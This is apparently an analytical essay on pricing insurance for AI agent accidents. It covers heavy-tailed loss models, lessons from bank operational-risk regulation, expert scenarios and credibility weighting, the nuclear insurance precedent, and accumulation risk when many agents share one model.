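It works because the logarithm of X/u has an average of 1/α when X follows a Pareto distribution. Its standard error is about α/√n.

Suppose an insurer has 50 losses above $10,000, about six months' worth in the running portfolio, and the Hill estimate is 1.2. The standard error is 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.87 to 1.53.

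| Tail index | Expected annual total | 99.9% quantile, single-loss approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (lower end) | infinite | $5.8 billion |
| 1.2 (estimate) | $6.0 million | $147 million |
| 1.53 (upper end) | $2.9 million | $18 million |

At one end of the interval, no premium would cover the expected losses, while at the other, $2,900 per firm would. Waiting for more losses narrows the interval slowly, since the insurer needs four times as many to halve the standard error. The interval is also valid only if the losses follow a power law, and 50 losses are too few to establish that.

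### Two curves for the same losses

A Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 and a minimum of $10,000 has a median of $17,800, and one loss in ten exceeds $68,100. A lognormal distribution matches both figures if the amount above $10,000 has a median of about $7,800 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.57. With 100 losses a year, the two curves compare as follows.

| Measure | Pareto, α = 1.2 | Shifted lognormal |
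|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $17,800 | $17,800 |
| Exceeded by 1 loss in 10 | $68,100 | $68,100 |
| Exceeded by 1 loss in 20 | $121,000 | $113,000 |
| Exceeded by 1 loss in 100 | $464,000 | $308,000 |
| 1-in-10-year single loss | $3.2 million | $1.0 million |
| 1-in-1,000-year single loss | $147 million | $6.2 million |
| Expected annual total | $6.0 million | $3.7 million |

The choice of curve would hardly matter to an insurer for losses below about $100,000, which make up 19 in 20 losses. At the 1-in-1,000-year loss, the curves differ by a factor of 24.

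The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to test a curve, measures the largest gap between the share of losses the curve predicts below each amount and the share observed. It rejects a fully specified curve at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 19 percentage points for 50 losses. The two curves are never more than about 1.8 points apart. The insurer would need some 6,000 losses, or 60 years of data, for the rejection limit to shrink to about 1.8 points.

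Counting the large losses is a better test here. The Pareto curve predicts one loss a year above $464,000, and the lognormal predicts about one every two years. After ten years, ten such losses would favour the Pareto curve, and five would favour the lognormal. After six months, the insurer would probably have seen none under either curve.

Comparing Hill estimates at several thresholds should also help in principle, but with 1,000 losses, too few exceed the high thresholds where the lognormal curve would look different from the Pareto. The estimate should stay near 1.2 for the Pareto curve and drift upwards for the lognormal, because the lognormal chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly as size to the power −1.3 near the 90th percentile and −1.8 near the 99th. The largest 1% of 1,000 losses is only ten, and the 95% interval around an estimate of 1.2 from ten losses runs from 0.5 to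 1.9, which includes 1.8.

An insurer can read the 99.9% quantile directly from its records, without fitting a curve, only if they include at least one year that bad, and such years occur about once in a thousand. A precise estimate needs many of them. Opdyke cites a calculation by Shevchenko in which getting within 10% of the true quantile takes 50,000 to 100,000 years of data, even with a fairly light-tailed lognormal severity. The same formula gives about 280,000 years for the running portfolio with α = 1.2.

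If the insurer knew that its losses followed a Pareto distribution and only α was uncertain, it could reach the same precision with about 37,000 losses, or 370 years of data. Assuming the curve's shape would therefore replace nearly all of the missing data. Opdyke points out that tests of fit have little power to confirm such an assumption, partly because losses are scarce and partly because they usually come from several different processes. He suspects that choosing the wrong curve accounts for a large part of the error in banks' capital estimates, although most researchers and practitioners have ignored this problem.

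### What banks found

The first large study, Moscadelli's *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), fitted a separate tail to each of the eight business lines in the Basel Committee's 2002 collection of bank losses. The fitted tails were so heavy that the mean was infinite in every line except asset management and retail brokerage. However, each line combined losses from many banks, and combining large and small banks can produce a heavier tail than any one bank's losses have.

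Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, fitted each bank separately instead of pooling the data. They had data from 23 institutions that took part in a 2004 US collection exercise, but kept only the seven with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. The median excluded bank had reported fewer than 200 losses, which they considered too few for a meaningful estimate from internal data.

Even the better records had obvious flaws. Banks had dated a disproportionate number of losses to the last day of a month, quarter or year. Losses of $100,000 were more common than losses of $90,000, probably because of rounding or because lawsuits settle for round sums. Banks often recorded far fewer losses in early years than in later ones because they were still building their reporting systems, so Dutta and Perry removed years that looked incomplete.

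For each bank and each severity model, they simulated a million years of losses and took the 99.9% quantile of the annual total as the capital estimate. They called an estimate reasonable if it was below 3% of the bank's assets, about eight times the median share that banks had reported. The exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions failed the goodness-of-fit tests at nearly every bank. Several heavier-tailed models passed at most banks but gave very different capital estimates.

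| Severity model | Capital estimates at the seven banks |
|---|---|
| Resampling of past losses | Median 0.27% of assets |
| g-and-h distribution | Median 0.79% of assets, reasonable at all seven |
| Truncated lognormal | Unreasonable at three |
| Generalised Pareto fitted to the largest 5% | More than the bank's total assets at three |

The generalised Pareto fits are the most relevant to agent insurers, because they follow the textbook procedure. Dutta and Perry moved the threshold so that the tail contained 10 losses, then 20, and so on up to 1,000. At three banks, the estimate of ξ was above 1 at essentially every threshold, which implies an infinite mean. At other banks, the capital estimate was reasonable at some thresholds and enormous at others. Plots of the estimates supported a range of thresholds, some giving low capital and some high. An automatic method for balancing bias against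 noise sometimes put all the losses in the tail, and sometimes hardly any. Tests of fit didn't narrow the choice, because the generalised Pareto curve passed at almost every threshold. Fitting a pure power law with the Hill estimator instead gave nearly identical results.

Part of the trouble may be that the theorem's approximation converges slowly. Dutta and Perry cite simulations by Mignola and Ugoccioni in which the true losses were lognormal, yet the fitted ξ was far too high even in fairly large samples. They conclude that the method may overstate capital in samples of fewer than 100,000 losses. In the example above, an insurer whose losses followed the lognormal curve could therefore fit a generalised Pareto tail and get a curve much closer to the Pareto.

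Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, which bends a normal variable Z into the shape of the losses:

X = A + B × [(e^(gZ) − 1)/g] × e^(hZ²/2).

In the g-and-h distribution, A sets the location, B the scale, g the skew and h the heaviness of the tail. This distribution fitted the largest losses better than the other models did, and its capital estimates were a similar share of assets at all seven banks. Dutta and Perry took this as a sign that operational losses have a regular pattern that the right model can capture.

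That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the paper judged the g-and-h fit from plots, without the formal tests it applied to the other models. It also chose among models partly by whether the capital estimates looked reasonable, which requires some knowledge of the right answer. For banks, that knowledge came from their size and the capital they already held. Insurers of AI agents have no such benchmark, so capital estimates of $6 million and $147 million could both look plausible.

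Resampling past losses avoids choosing a curve, but it assumes that no future loss will exceed the largest one on record. In the running portfolio with α = 1.2, the largest loss in a year is most likely to be $280,000. An insurer that resampled a typical first year would treat a $1 million loss as impossible, though it should expect one about every two and a half years.

### When one loss moves the estimate

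Capital estimates can also change sharply from one year to the next. In the example with 50 losses and a Hill estimate of 1.2, one more loss of $10 million would lower the Hill estimate to 1.05. With the frequency still at 100 losses a year, the expected annual total would rise from $6 million to $21 million and the 99.9% quantile from $147 million to $578 million. That one claim would increase the insurer's modeled capital requirement by more than $400 million.

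In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009) examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data available to them. They judged many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the regulations instead. Mignola, then chair of the ORX loss data consortium, told a conference that the standard was fundamentally flawed because one or a few very large losses dominate the data, according to Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015) warn in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* that small changes in the data can dramatically change the models' results.

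A loss at one bank can also change another bank's estimates. Commerzbank, a German bank, once reported a lower capital ratio partly because other banks' losses had entered the external databases that its model used. GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk* cites this as proof that the rules had become bizarre. But the adjustment has some justification, because a rare loss at one bank is evidence about what could happen at others. An insurer of AI agents would likewise want to raise its estimates after a disaster at a competitor's customer, but it would struggle to decide by how much, because the answer depends so heavily on a single event.

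### Limiting the influence of large losses

Robust estimators put a limit on how far any one loss can move the result. Horbenko and colleagues use them for bank data because a large loss may be a freak event that will never recur, and nobody can tell from the data alone. They start from the assumption that most losses follow the chosen model F but a small share ε comes from some unknown distribution H, so that the actual distribution is

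(1 − ε)F + εH.

A robust estimator aims to recover the parameters of F without being thrown off by H.

A simple version adapts the Hill estimator. The insurer records any loss above $1 million only as "more than $1 million", enters it in the sum as $1 million, and leaves it out of the count in the numerator. In the example with 50 losses, all assumed to be below $1 million, adding one loss above $1 million lowers the estimate from 1.2 to 1.08, whether that loss is $2 million or $10 billion. Under the ordinary estimator, a $10 billion loss would lower the estimate to 0.92 and make the fitted mean infinite.

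Horbenko and colleagues acknowledge that robust estimators are less precise than classical ones when the model is exactly right. The difference is small here. If losses really follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, only about one in 250 exceeds $1 million, so recording those less exactly has little effect on precision. Even a limit of $68,100, which affects one loss in ten, would raise the standard error by only about 5%.

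The larger problem is that the estimator gives less weight to the losses an insurer most needs to know about. Suppose that 98% of agent accidents follow the Pareto curve with α = 1.2 and the other 2% come from a separate cause, such as an agent with access to a payment system, and cost $10 million each. Of 100 accidents a year, two would be of this kind and cost $20 million in total, while the other 98 would cost about $5.9 million. An estimator that ignored the 2% would describe the ordinary accidents well but miss more than three-quarters of the expected cost.

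Horbenko and colleagues note that regulators want above all to avoid underestimates. An insurer could still benefit from a robust fit if it modelled the rare accidents separately, but it would then need another source of information about them, such as expert scenarios.

*Robust quantification of the exposure to operational risk* proposes capping the loss from any single event, which makes the risk figures more stable and less dependent on the choice of curve. In the two-curve example, a $10 million cap would reduce the 1-in-1,000-year loss under the Pareto from $147 million to $10 million and leave the lognormal figure at $6.2 million. An insurer can set the cap through its policy limits, but a bank facing lawsuits and fines would have to guess its maximum loss.

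### Why regulators withdrew the models

The Basel Committee introduced the idea of operational risk in 1998, after trading scandals such as the one that destroyed Barings, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Fed Runs Fools Errand on Bank Capital Rules* (2023). Under the committee's later Basel II rules, as Dutta and Perry describe them, a bank could choose to hold capital equal to 15% of its gross income, between 12% and 18% of each business line's income, or the amount given by its own model. US regulators planned to require many large banks to use their own models.

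The models were meant to reward banks that managed their risks well, and to reflect differences between banks that a percentage of income would miss. Of the seven banks in *A Tale of Tails*, all but one used a Poisson distribution for the number of losses and five used some form of extreme value theory, but their models for the size of losses varied widely. Two banks with similar losses could hold very different amounts of capital because they had chosen different curves or thresholds, and a bank had an incentive to choose whichever gave the lower figure.

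In 2016 the committee proposed replacing all existing approaches, including banks' own models, with a single formula. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) objected that the formula was unstable, insensitive to risk and super-additive, meaning that a merged bank can need more capital than the two separate banks together. They also questioned its implications for risk across the banking system. Opdyke (2017) described the criticism from operational risk specialists as universal and noted that the committee had postponed adoption several times.

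The committee nevertheless adopted a version of the formula in December 2017. It multiplies a business indicator component (BIC), based on the bank's income and volume of activity, by an internal loss multiplier:

Capital = BIC × ln[e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8].

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. The multiplier is 1 when LC equals BIC.

The objections still apply to this version to some extent:

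- **Instability.** Take a bank with a BIC and a loss component of €1 billion each, and so €1 billion of capital. A single new loss of €1 billion adds €100 million to the ten-year average and €1.5 billion to the loss component. The capital requirement rises by about 33%, and falls again when the loss drops out of the ten-year window.
- **Insensitivity to risk.** The formula uses only average losses. Two banks of the same size that each lose €3 million a year on average get the same requirement, even if one has exponential losses and the other the heavy-tailed Pareto pattern.
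- **Super-additivity.** The BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of the business indicator and 15% of the next €29 billion. Two banks with an indicator of €1 billion each have a BIC of €120 million apiece, or €240 million together. If they merge, it becomes €270 million.

The first objection is less serious than it sounds, because the capital figure in the earlier Hill example nearly quadrupled after one loss. The second is harder to answer, because the formula doesn't estimate how bad a rare year could be, and a bank that fixes the cause of its losses waits up to ten years for the full benefit. The committee accepted less information about each bank's risk in return for figures that supervisors could compare and banks could not easily manipulate.

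National regulators may also set the loss multiplier to 1, which makes a bank's own losses irrelevant to its requirement. The European Union did this when it applied its version of the rules in January 2025, so its formula depends only on the size and type of a bank's business. US regulators were still revising their rules in December 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives.

Lack of data can't fully explain the retreat. The same article describes an industry database that had collected over a million losses, totaling €592 billion, from 105 banks in 20 years. That would be enough to reach the 99.9% quantile for a single bank with 1,000 losses a year, if all the losses came from that bank and nothing had changed over time. Losses from other banks are a poor substitute for a bank's own records. Records of agent accidents would have the same weakness even if they grew as large, because firms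 use agents for very different work.

Fitted tails may still have some uses for AI agents, despite the models' failure in bank regulation. Regulators needed a 99.9% quantile that was accurate and comparable between banks, but an insurer that sells cover with a $1 million limit needs to know much less about the extreme tail.

### What cyber losses add

The data behind cyber insurance models are too limited to provide a ready-made tail index for AI agents. In *Cyber-insurance pricing models*, Bardopoulos (2025) reviewed existing models and found that more of them dealt with the frequency of losses than with their cost. Several assumed that every incident costs the same, which removes the tail. Few severity models used real cyber losses. Biener, Eling and Wirfs did use them, but had to pick out the cyber cases from a database of operational losses.

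The reviewed models also differ in the shape of the severity distribution, using lognormal, gamma and Weibull distributions as well as generalised Pareto tails. As in the two-curve example, these can fit ordinary losses about equally well but give very different extremes.

For his own calculations, Bardopoulos compared 20 data sources and chose the Ponemon Institute's surveys of the cost of data breaches. The surveys estimate what each organisation spent on detection, notification and response, and how much business it lost. For 2015 the costs appeared only in a chart, so he used software to read them off the image and corrected eight points by hand. He considered the surveys the most suitable of the 20 sources but called their accuracy questionable for actuarial pricing.

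Some studies measure a breach by the number of personal records exposed, which is easier to find than the cost. The resulting tail index isn't an index of dollar losses. Suppose that the number of records has a tail index α and that the cost grows as the number of records to the power c. The chance that the cost exceeds y then falls as

y^(−α/c).

If α is 0.7 for records and c is 0.5, the tail index for cost is 1.4 and the expected cost is finite. If c is 0.8, the index is 0.875 and the expected cost is infinite. With these invented values of c, two analysts could start with the same breaches and disagree about whether the risk is insurable. Bardopoulos describes a model by Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest that estimated total cost with a separate regression for the cost of a breach. Any error in such a regression carries over into the tail.

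The same problem would arise if an insurer measured agent accidents by files deleted or transactions affected.

Bardopoulos uses his severity data to calculate increased limit factors, which insurers use to price higher policy limits. If the frequency stays the same, the factor for raising the limit on each loss from a to b is

E[min(X, b)] / E[min(X, a)].

Raising the limit from $1 million to $10 million should add about 18% to the expected cost under the Pareto curve but only 2% under the lognormal, even though both curves were fitted to the same ordinary losses. An insurer that priced with the lognormal when the Pareto was correct would sell the extra $9 million of cover for about a tenth of its expected cost. Losses above $1 million would occur about every two and a half years instead of once in ten years, as the insurer expected.

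## Can expert scenarios and borrowed loss data fill the gap?

Expert judgement and other firms' losses can give an insurer a usable estimate of how often moderately rare accidents happen. They help much less with the rare, very large losses that determine how much capital an insurer needs, because it won't see enough of those losses to correct a bad starting assumption. Banks spent years combining outside information with their own records, and researchers have begun to adapt similar methods to AI. The most encouraging precedent is nuclear insurance, where insurers set premiums for reactor accidents with almost no claims to learn from.

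### What banks combined

Under Basel II, a bank that set capital with its own model had to use data on its own losses and on relevant losses at other firms, account for its business environment and internal controls, and use scenario analysis. In scenario analysis, people who know the business imagine a specific bad event, such as a failed payment system, and estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost.

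Shevchenko and Wüthrich explain in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) that none of these sources is good enough alone. A bank's own history contains too few large losses, other banks' losses are hard to use because banks differ in size, and scenarios are very subjective. In *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (2009), Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich call combining the sources an unresolved challenge.

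Many banks improvised ways to combine their own loss data with external data. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) describes how a bank might estimate frequency from its own losses but fit severity to a mixture of its own and external ones. If the external database has a higher recording threshold, the frequency and severity estimates describe different sets of losses.

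### Credibility weighting

Actuaries have a standard way to average a firm's own record with outside information:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × outside rate, with Z = n / (n + k).

n is the number of years of own data, and k is the number of years of data that the outside information is worth. As n grows, Z approaches 1 and the outside information counts for less and less.

The same formula follows from Bayes' rule under two assumptions. The number of events in a year is Poisson with an unknown rate λ, and a gamma distribution with mean a/k describes what the insurer believes about λ before it sees the firm's record. This starting distribution is the prior. If the firm then has N events in n years, the updated distribution, or posterior, is also a gamma, with mean

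(a + N) / (k + n).

The prior therefore works like k earlier years in which a events happened. Suppose experts expect one serious accident every ten years, and the insurer treats their view as worth five years of data, so k = 5 and a = 0.5. After three years without an accident, the estimate falls from 0.1 a year to 0.5/8, or about 0.06. If one accident happens in those three years, the estimate rises to 1.5/8, or about 0.19. The firm's record alone would give an estimate of 0 in the first case and about 0.33 in the second.

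An insurer with data on many firms can estimate k, which equals the average rate divided by the variance of the rate between firms. In the example, k = 5 implies that firms' rates have a standard deviation of 0.14 around the average of 0.1. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, k would be 40, and the same two records would move the estimate only to 0.09 or 0.12. Nobody has published such data for agents, so for now insurers must set k by judgement too.

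Analysts can measure accident frequency per agent run instead of per year. One million runs without an accident give an upper bound of about three accidents per million runs, but no best estimate. If analysts add a prior of one accident per million runs and give it the weight of 500,000 runs of data, the estimate becomes a third of an accident per million runs.

### Adding expert opinions

Credibility weighting in this form combines two sources, and Lambrigger and colleagues extended it to three. Industry data set the prior for a bank's loss rate, and the bank's own annual counts update it as before. The method treats each expert's opinion as a noisy measurement of the bank's true rate, correct on average. For a bank of constant size, the posterior density of the rate λ is proportional to

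λ^ν × e^(−ωλ − φ/λ),

with ν = a − 1 − Ms + N, ω = k + n and φ = Msv. M is the number of experts, v is their average opinion, and s is one divided by the square of their relative error, so an error of 50% gives s = 4. The term φ/λ makes rates far below the experts' average very unlikely.

Lambrigger and colleagues tested the method on 15 years of simulated losses with a true rate of 0.6 a year. The industry average was 0.5, and one expert estimated the bank's rate at 0.7, with a relative error of 50%. Their formulas give the following estimates.

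| Sources used | After 4 years, no losses | After 15 years, 10 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Own losses | 0 | 0.67 |
| Own losses and industry data | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Own losses, industry data and expert | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The outside information helps most in the early years, when an insurer of agents would need it. Even an expert who said 0.4 would have improved the four-year estimate, to 0.38. But the example makes the method look better than it is, because both outside sources were fairly close to the truth. An expert who said 0.06, a tenth of the true rate, would have lowered the estimate to 0.15 after four years, and it would still have been 0.46 after fifteen.

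### Problems with pools and workshops

An insurer needs to scale other firms' losses before using them. Lambrigger and colleagues multiply a bank's rate of losses by a measure of its size, such as gross income, staff or number of transactions. For agents, the right measure again depends heavily on whether the insurer counts firms or runs. Severity is harder still to scale, since a firm twice as large doesn't necessarily suffer losses twice as large.

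Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that both internal and external data have a survival bias, because they typically lack the losses of companies that collapsed. A start-up that closes after its agent destroys the only copy of its customer records may never report the loss. AIUC's report on agent insurance recommends that insurers build a shared incident database, and cites CyberAcuView, the insurers' cyber data venture, as a model. A pool of insurance claims would suffer less from survival bias, since insurers keep their files on customers that have closed, but it would still leave out uninsured firms.

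Scenario workshops have their own biases. People tend to stay close to the first figure they hear, an effect called anchoring, and to give ranges that are too narrow. If a workshop on agents opens with the PocketOS deletion, its estimates may cluster around accidents of that size.

Lambrigger and colleagues suggest estimating the experts' error from how much they disagree, so agreement between experts can look like strong evidence. Suppose three experts put the rate of serious accidents at 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 a year. Their estimated relative error is 20%, so s = 25, and the method gives the three opinions together about as much weight as 75 observed losses. At one loss every ten years, a firm would need 750 years to collect that many. If all three experts had read the same news reports, their opinions would deserve far less weight. Lambrigger and colleagues accept that real experts are not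 independent and suggest setting a minimum level of uncertainty that no amount of data can remove.

For very rare losses, the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose one insurer believes its portfolio will have a loss above $100 million once in 100 years, and another believes once in 1,000 years. Both use a gamma prior with a = 0.5. After ten years without such a loss, their estimates are once in 120 years and once in 1,020 years, which still differ by a factor of more than eight.

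Severity has the same problem. Lambrigger and colleagues also update the Pareto tail index α this way. Suppose a pool suggests an α of 1.5, given the same weight as 20 observed losses, and the insurer's own 50 losses give a Hill estimate of 1.2. The combined estimate is 1.27, but the posterior puts a probability of about 3% on values of 1 or below, which is enough to make the expected loss infinite. Lambrigger and colleagues note that a modeller can rule out such values, but then the expected loss is finite only by assumption.

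### Borrowed distributions for AI

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a distribution from a comparable process until an AI system has its own data. One version starts with the distribution of the non-AI process, refits it as data arrive, and switches to a heavier tail if tests reject the fit. The other keeps a known distribution for most outcomes and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

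P(X > x) = (1 − ε) × P(known process exceeds x) + ε × P(extreme failure exceeds x).

Perrier gives the example of a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods. Most picking times follow a distribution fitted to earlier machines, and the rest follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalised Pareto.

An insurer could treat agents the same way. For example, it could borrow the exponential pattern, with an average loss of $30,000, from records of employee mistakes, then assume that 1% of agent losses are extreme, starting at $1 million with α = 1.2.

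| Added tail | Expected annual total for 100 losses |
|---|---|
| None | $3 million |
| ε = 0.1%, α = 1.2 | $3.6 million |
| ε = 1%, α = 1.2 | $9 million |
| ε = 1%, α = 1.1 | $14 million |

Two-thirds or more of the expected cost in the last two rows comes from the added tail, for which the borrowed data provide no evidence. Perrier initially relies on expert judgement for ε and the weight of the tail. A few years of claims would show whether extreme losses happen once a year or once a decade, but α would stay uncertain for much longer. The borrowed distribution is therefore most useful for small losses, which an insurer could soon estimate from its own claims anyway.

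### A six-step method for AI risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, rely on experts more directly. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using historical data where possible.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
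5. Ask experts how each factor changes when attackers have an AI system of a given capability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The annual harm from deliberate misuse is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network and then stealing data.

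The experts first estimate each factor alone, then discuss their estimates as a group, and then revise them. For each factor they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. They repeat the exercise for about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, assuming each time that the AI can do that task but nothing harder. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

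The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time. If one expert expects ten times as much damage as another, the final distribution includes both estimates, whereas simply averaging them would hide the disagreement.

Murray and colleagues also ran a small test relevant to anchoring. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve estimated probabilities with supporting reasons, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but it comes from one person reviewing figures in his own field, and few people yet have comparable experience of agent accidents.

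*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them. To scale up the estimation, the researchers also simulated experts by prompting a language model with different professional profiles. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage for seven of the nine kinds of attack.

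The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. An insurer would face the same problem, since frequency and severity are both quantities and the most capable agents have the least history. The simulated experts gave lower and more confident estimates of total risk, but if they share one underlying model, their agreement is weak evidence. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

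The method also handles extreme losses poorly. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage, but a single attack can cost far more than the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that relying on these ranges probably understates the total when losses are heavy-tailed, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

Accidents would need different factors, because they involve no attacker. In the running example, the 1,000 firms' agents might attempt 5 million deletions a year. If one in 10,000 is a mistake and existing checks miss one mistake in five, the firms have 100 losses a year. At $30,000 each, these total $3 million. Experts may find these factors easier to judge than the total. But if the mistake rate, the miss rate and the average cost could each be wrong by a factor of 3, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 7 if the errors are independent,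 and by 27 if they are all in the same direction.

### Deriving the model from the mechanism

Actuaries usually choose a loss distribution from a standard list and check how well it fits. *Loss Modelling from First Principles* (Parodi, Thrumble and colleagues, 2024) explores deriving the distribution from the way losses arise. Standard distributions can fit poorly even when data are plentiful. For around 10,000 British employers' liability claims, the paper reports a probability far below 0.1% that the claims came from a lognormal distribution.

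One model of fire losses represents a property as a network. A fire starts at a random point and spreads along each connection with some probability, and the loss is the value of everything it reaches. Simulating thousands of fires gives a severity distribution without using claims data.

An agent's access to a firm's systems could form a similar network, with credentials as the connections. At PocketOS, the database and its latest backups were in one storage volume, so a single command reached both. Suppose a deletion costs $50,000 if a backup survives and $2 million if none does. If 5% of deletions also reach the backups, the average cost is $147,500. If storing the backups separately lowered that share to 0.5%, the average would fall to about $60,000. An insurer could estimate those percentages by inspecting the firm's systems, without waiting for claims.

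Parodi and colleagues also find a natural explanation for power-law losses in random growth. In a simple version, the cost of an undetected error grows by a constant percentage each day, and each day brings the same chance that someone finds it. The final cost then follows a Pareto distribution with

α = detection rate / growth rate.

If the cost grows at 10% a day and the detection rate is 15% a day, α is 1.5. If detection slows to 10% a day, α falls to 1 and the expected loss becomes infinite. Losses from agents that fail silently would therefore have a heavier tail than losses from agents whose mistakes are obvious, even if both make mistakes equally often. The growth can't continue forever, since a firm eventually runs out of money. Nobody has measured either rate for agents, but a firm could measure its detection rate long before it had enough large losses to fit a tail.

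### Which losses resemble agent accidents?

Employee error is the recorded type of loss most similar to agent accidents. People also delete the wrong files and pay the wrong accounts, and banks have recorded such losses for years. But those losses occurred under controls designed for human speed, such as a second signature or a colleague who notices something odd. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, which leaves little time for either. Employees' mistakes are also fairly independent of one another, while a thousand agents running on one model may all make the same mistake.

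Records of software outages are more useful for severity, because they show what an hour of lost service costs a business. They also include failures of shared suppliers, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). But an outage is usually obvious within minutes, so these records are a poor guide to losses from an agent that keeps working and gets things wrong.

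Cyber claims cover many of the same costs as agent accidents, but their frequency is much less transferable because it depends on how many criminals are active and whom they choose to attack. Cyber insurance also illustrates a limit of expert scenarios, which is that experts can't estimate the frequency of an event none of them has thought of. Trout, who works for the agent insurer AIUC, notes that claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to attackers taking advantage of the move to remote work during the pandemic. He concludes that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognised it, but fail badly with risks they have not considered.

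An insurer of agents could reasonably estimate frequency per action from data on employee error, and recovery costs from data on cyber claims and outages. It should then give these estimates a low k, so that its own claims soon outweigh them.

### The nuclear precedent

American insurers began covering commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, before there was any useful record of accidents. They pooled their capacity in a joint body, now called American Nuclear Insurers, and a 1957 law provided government support for losses above their cover. Inspectors rate each site, and the rating can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's assessments.

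He also cites a 1981 study by Chernick and colleagues, which inferred from the premiums that insurers were assuming about one accident with serious core damage in every 400 reactor-years. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 study for the US government, had estimated one in every 20,000, a rate 50 times lower. According to Trout, a 1992 retrospective study of actual events by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed that the insurers had been more accurate.

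Two things complicate the comparison. The 1981 study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the premiums may have reflected a partial meltdown that the Rasmussen team could not have known about. Premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. If those made up half the premium, the same premium would imply one accident in 800 reactor-years.

Later experience falls between the two figures. With roughly 400 reactors worldwide, the insurers' rate would mean about one serious accident a year, and the government's about one every 50 years. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, predicted an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within about ten years, or one in several thousand reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the study measures accidents by cost, not core damage, and reactors may have become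 safer since 1981. The insurers' rate was probably closer to the truth for the reactors they insured at the time, but too pessimistic as a long-run forecast.

Their success was also limited to frequency and to losses within their policy limits. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* fitted a Pareto curve to damage from nuclear accidents and found that the expected damage is infinite unless the curve has a maximum. American Nuclear Insurers never had to price the tail of that curve because its cover is capped, and the cap has not grown substantially since 1957 after inflation. An insurer that sells $25 million of agent cover similarly does not have to price losses above that amount.

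## What changes when many agents run on the same model?

When many agents run on the same model, one fault can cause losses at many firms at once, so selling more policies no longer makes an insurer's results predictable. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Their claims records contain little evidence about it because most years pass without a shared failure.

### One cause, many policies

Insurance normally works because independent losses average out. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) gives the standard result that the scatter of total losses, relative to their mean, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of customers. With 100 times as many customers, the relative scatter is one-tenth as large.

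*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* models what happens when a common shock breaks this rule. In any year, with probability q, the shock hits every policy. Let Y_id be the loss on one policy in an ordinary year, when policies' losses are independent, and Y_sys the loss on one policy in a shock year. The expected loss per policy is

(1 − q)E[Y_id] + qE[Y_sys].

The average loss per policy varies partly because some customers are luckier than others, and that part shrinks as n grows. It also varies because the shock either happens or doesn't, which moves the average from E[Y_id] to E[Y_sys] however many policies there are. As n grows, the variance of the average therefore tends to

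q(1 − q)(E[Y_sys] − E[Y_id])².

Suppose the shock has a 1% chance of happening each year and costs every customer $2 million. In a year without the shock, each customer has a 2% chance of a $250,000 claim, for an expected loss of $5,000. Over all years, the expected loss per policy is about $25,000, and the standard deviation of the average loss per policy never falls below about $198,500, however many policies the insurer sells. The table compares this portfolio with one in which each customer has the same 1% chance of a $2 million loss, but independently of the others.

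| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent | The same, with a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $201,500 | $201,500 |
| 100 | $20,200 | $198,500 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $198,500 |
| 1 million | $200 | $198,500 |

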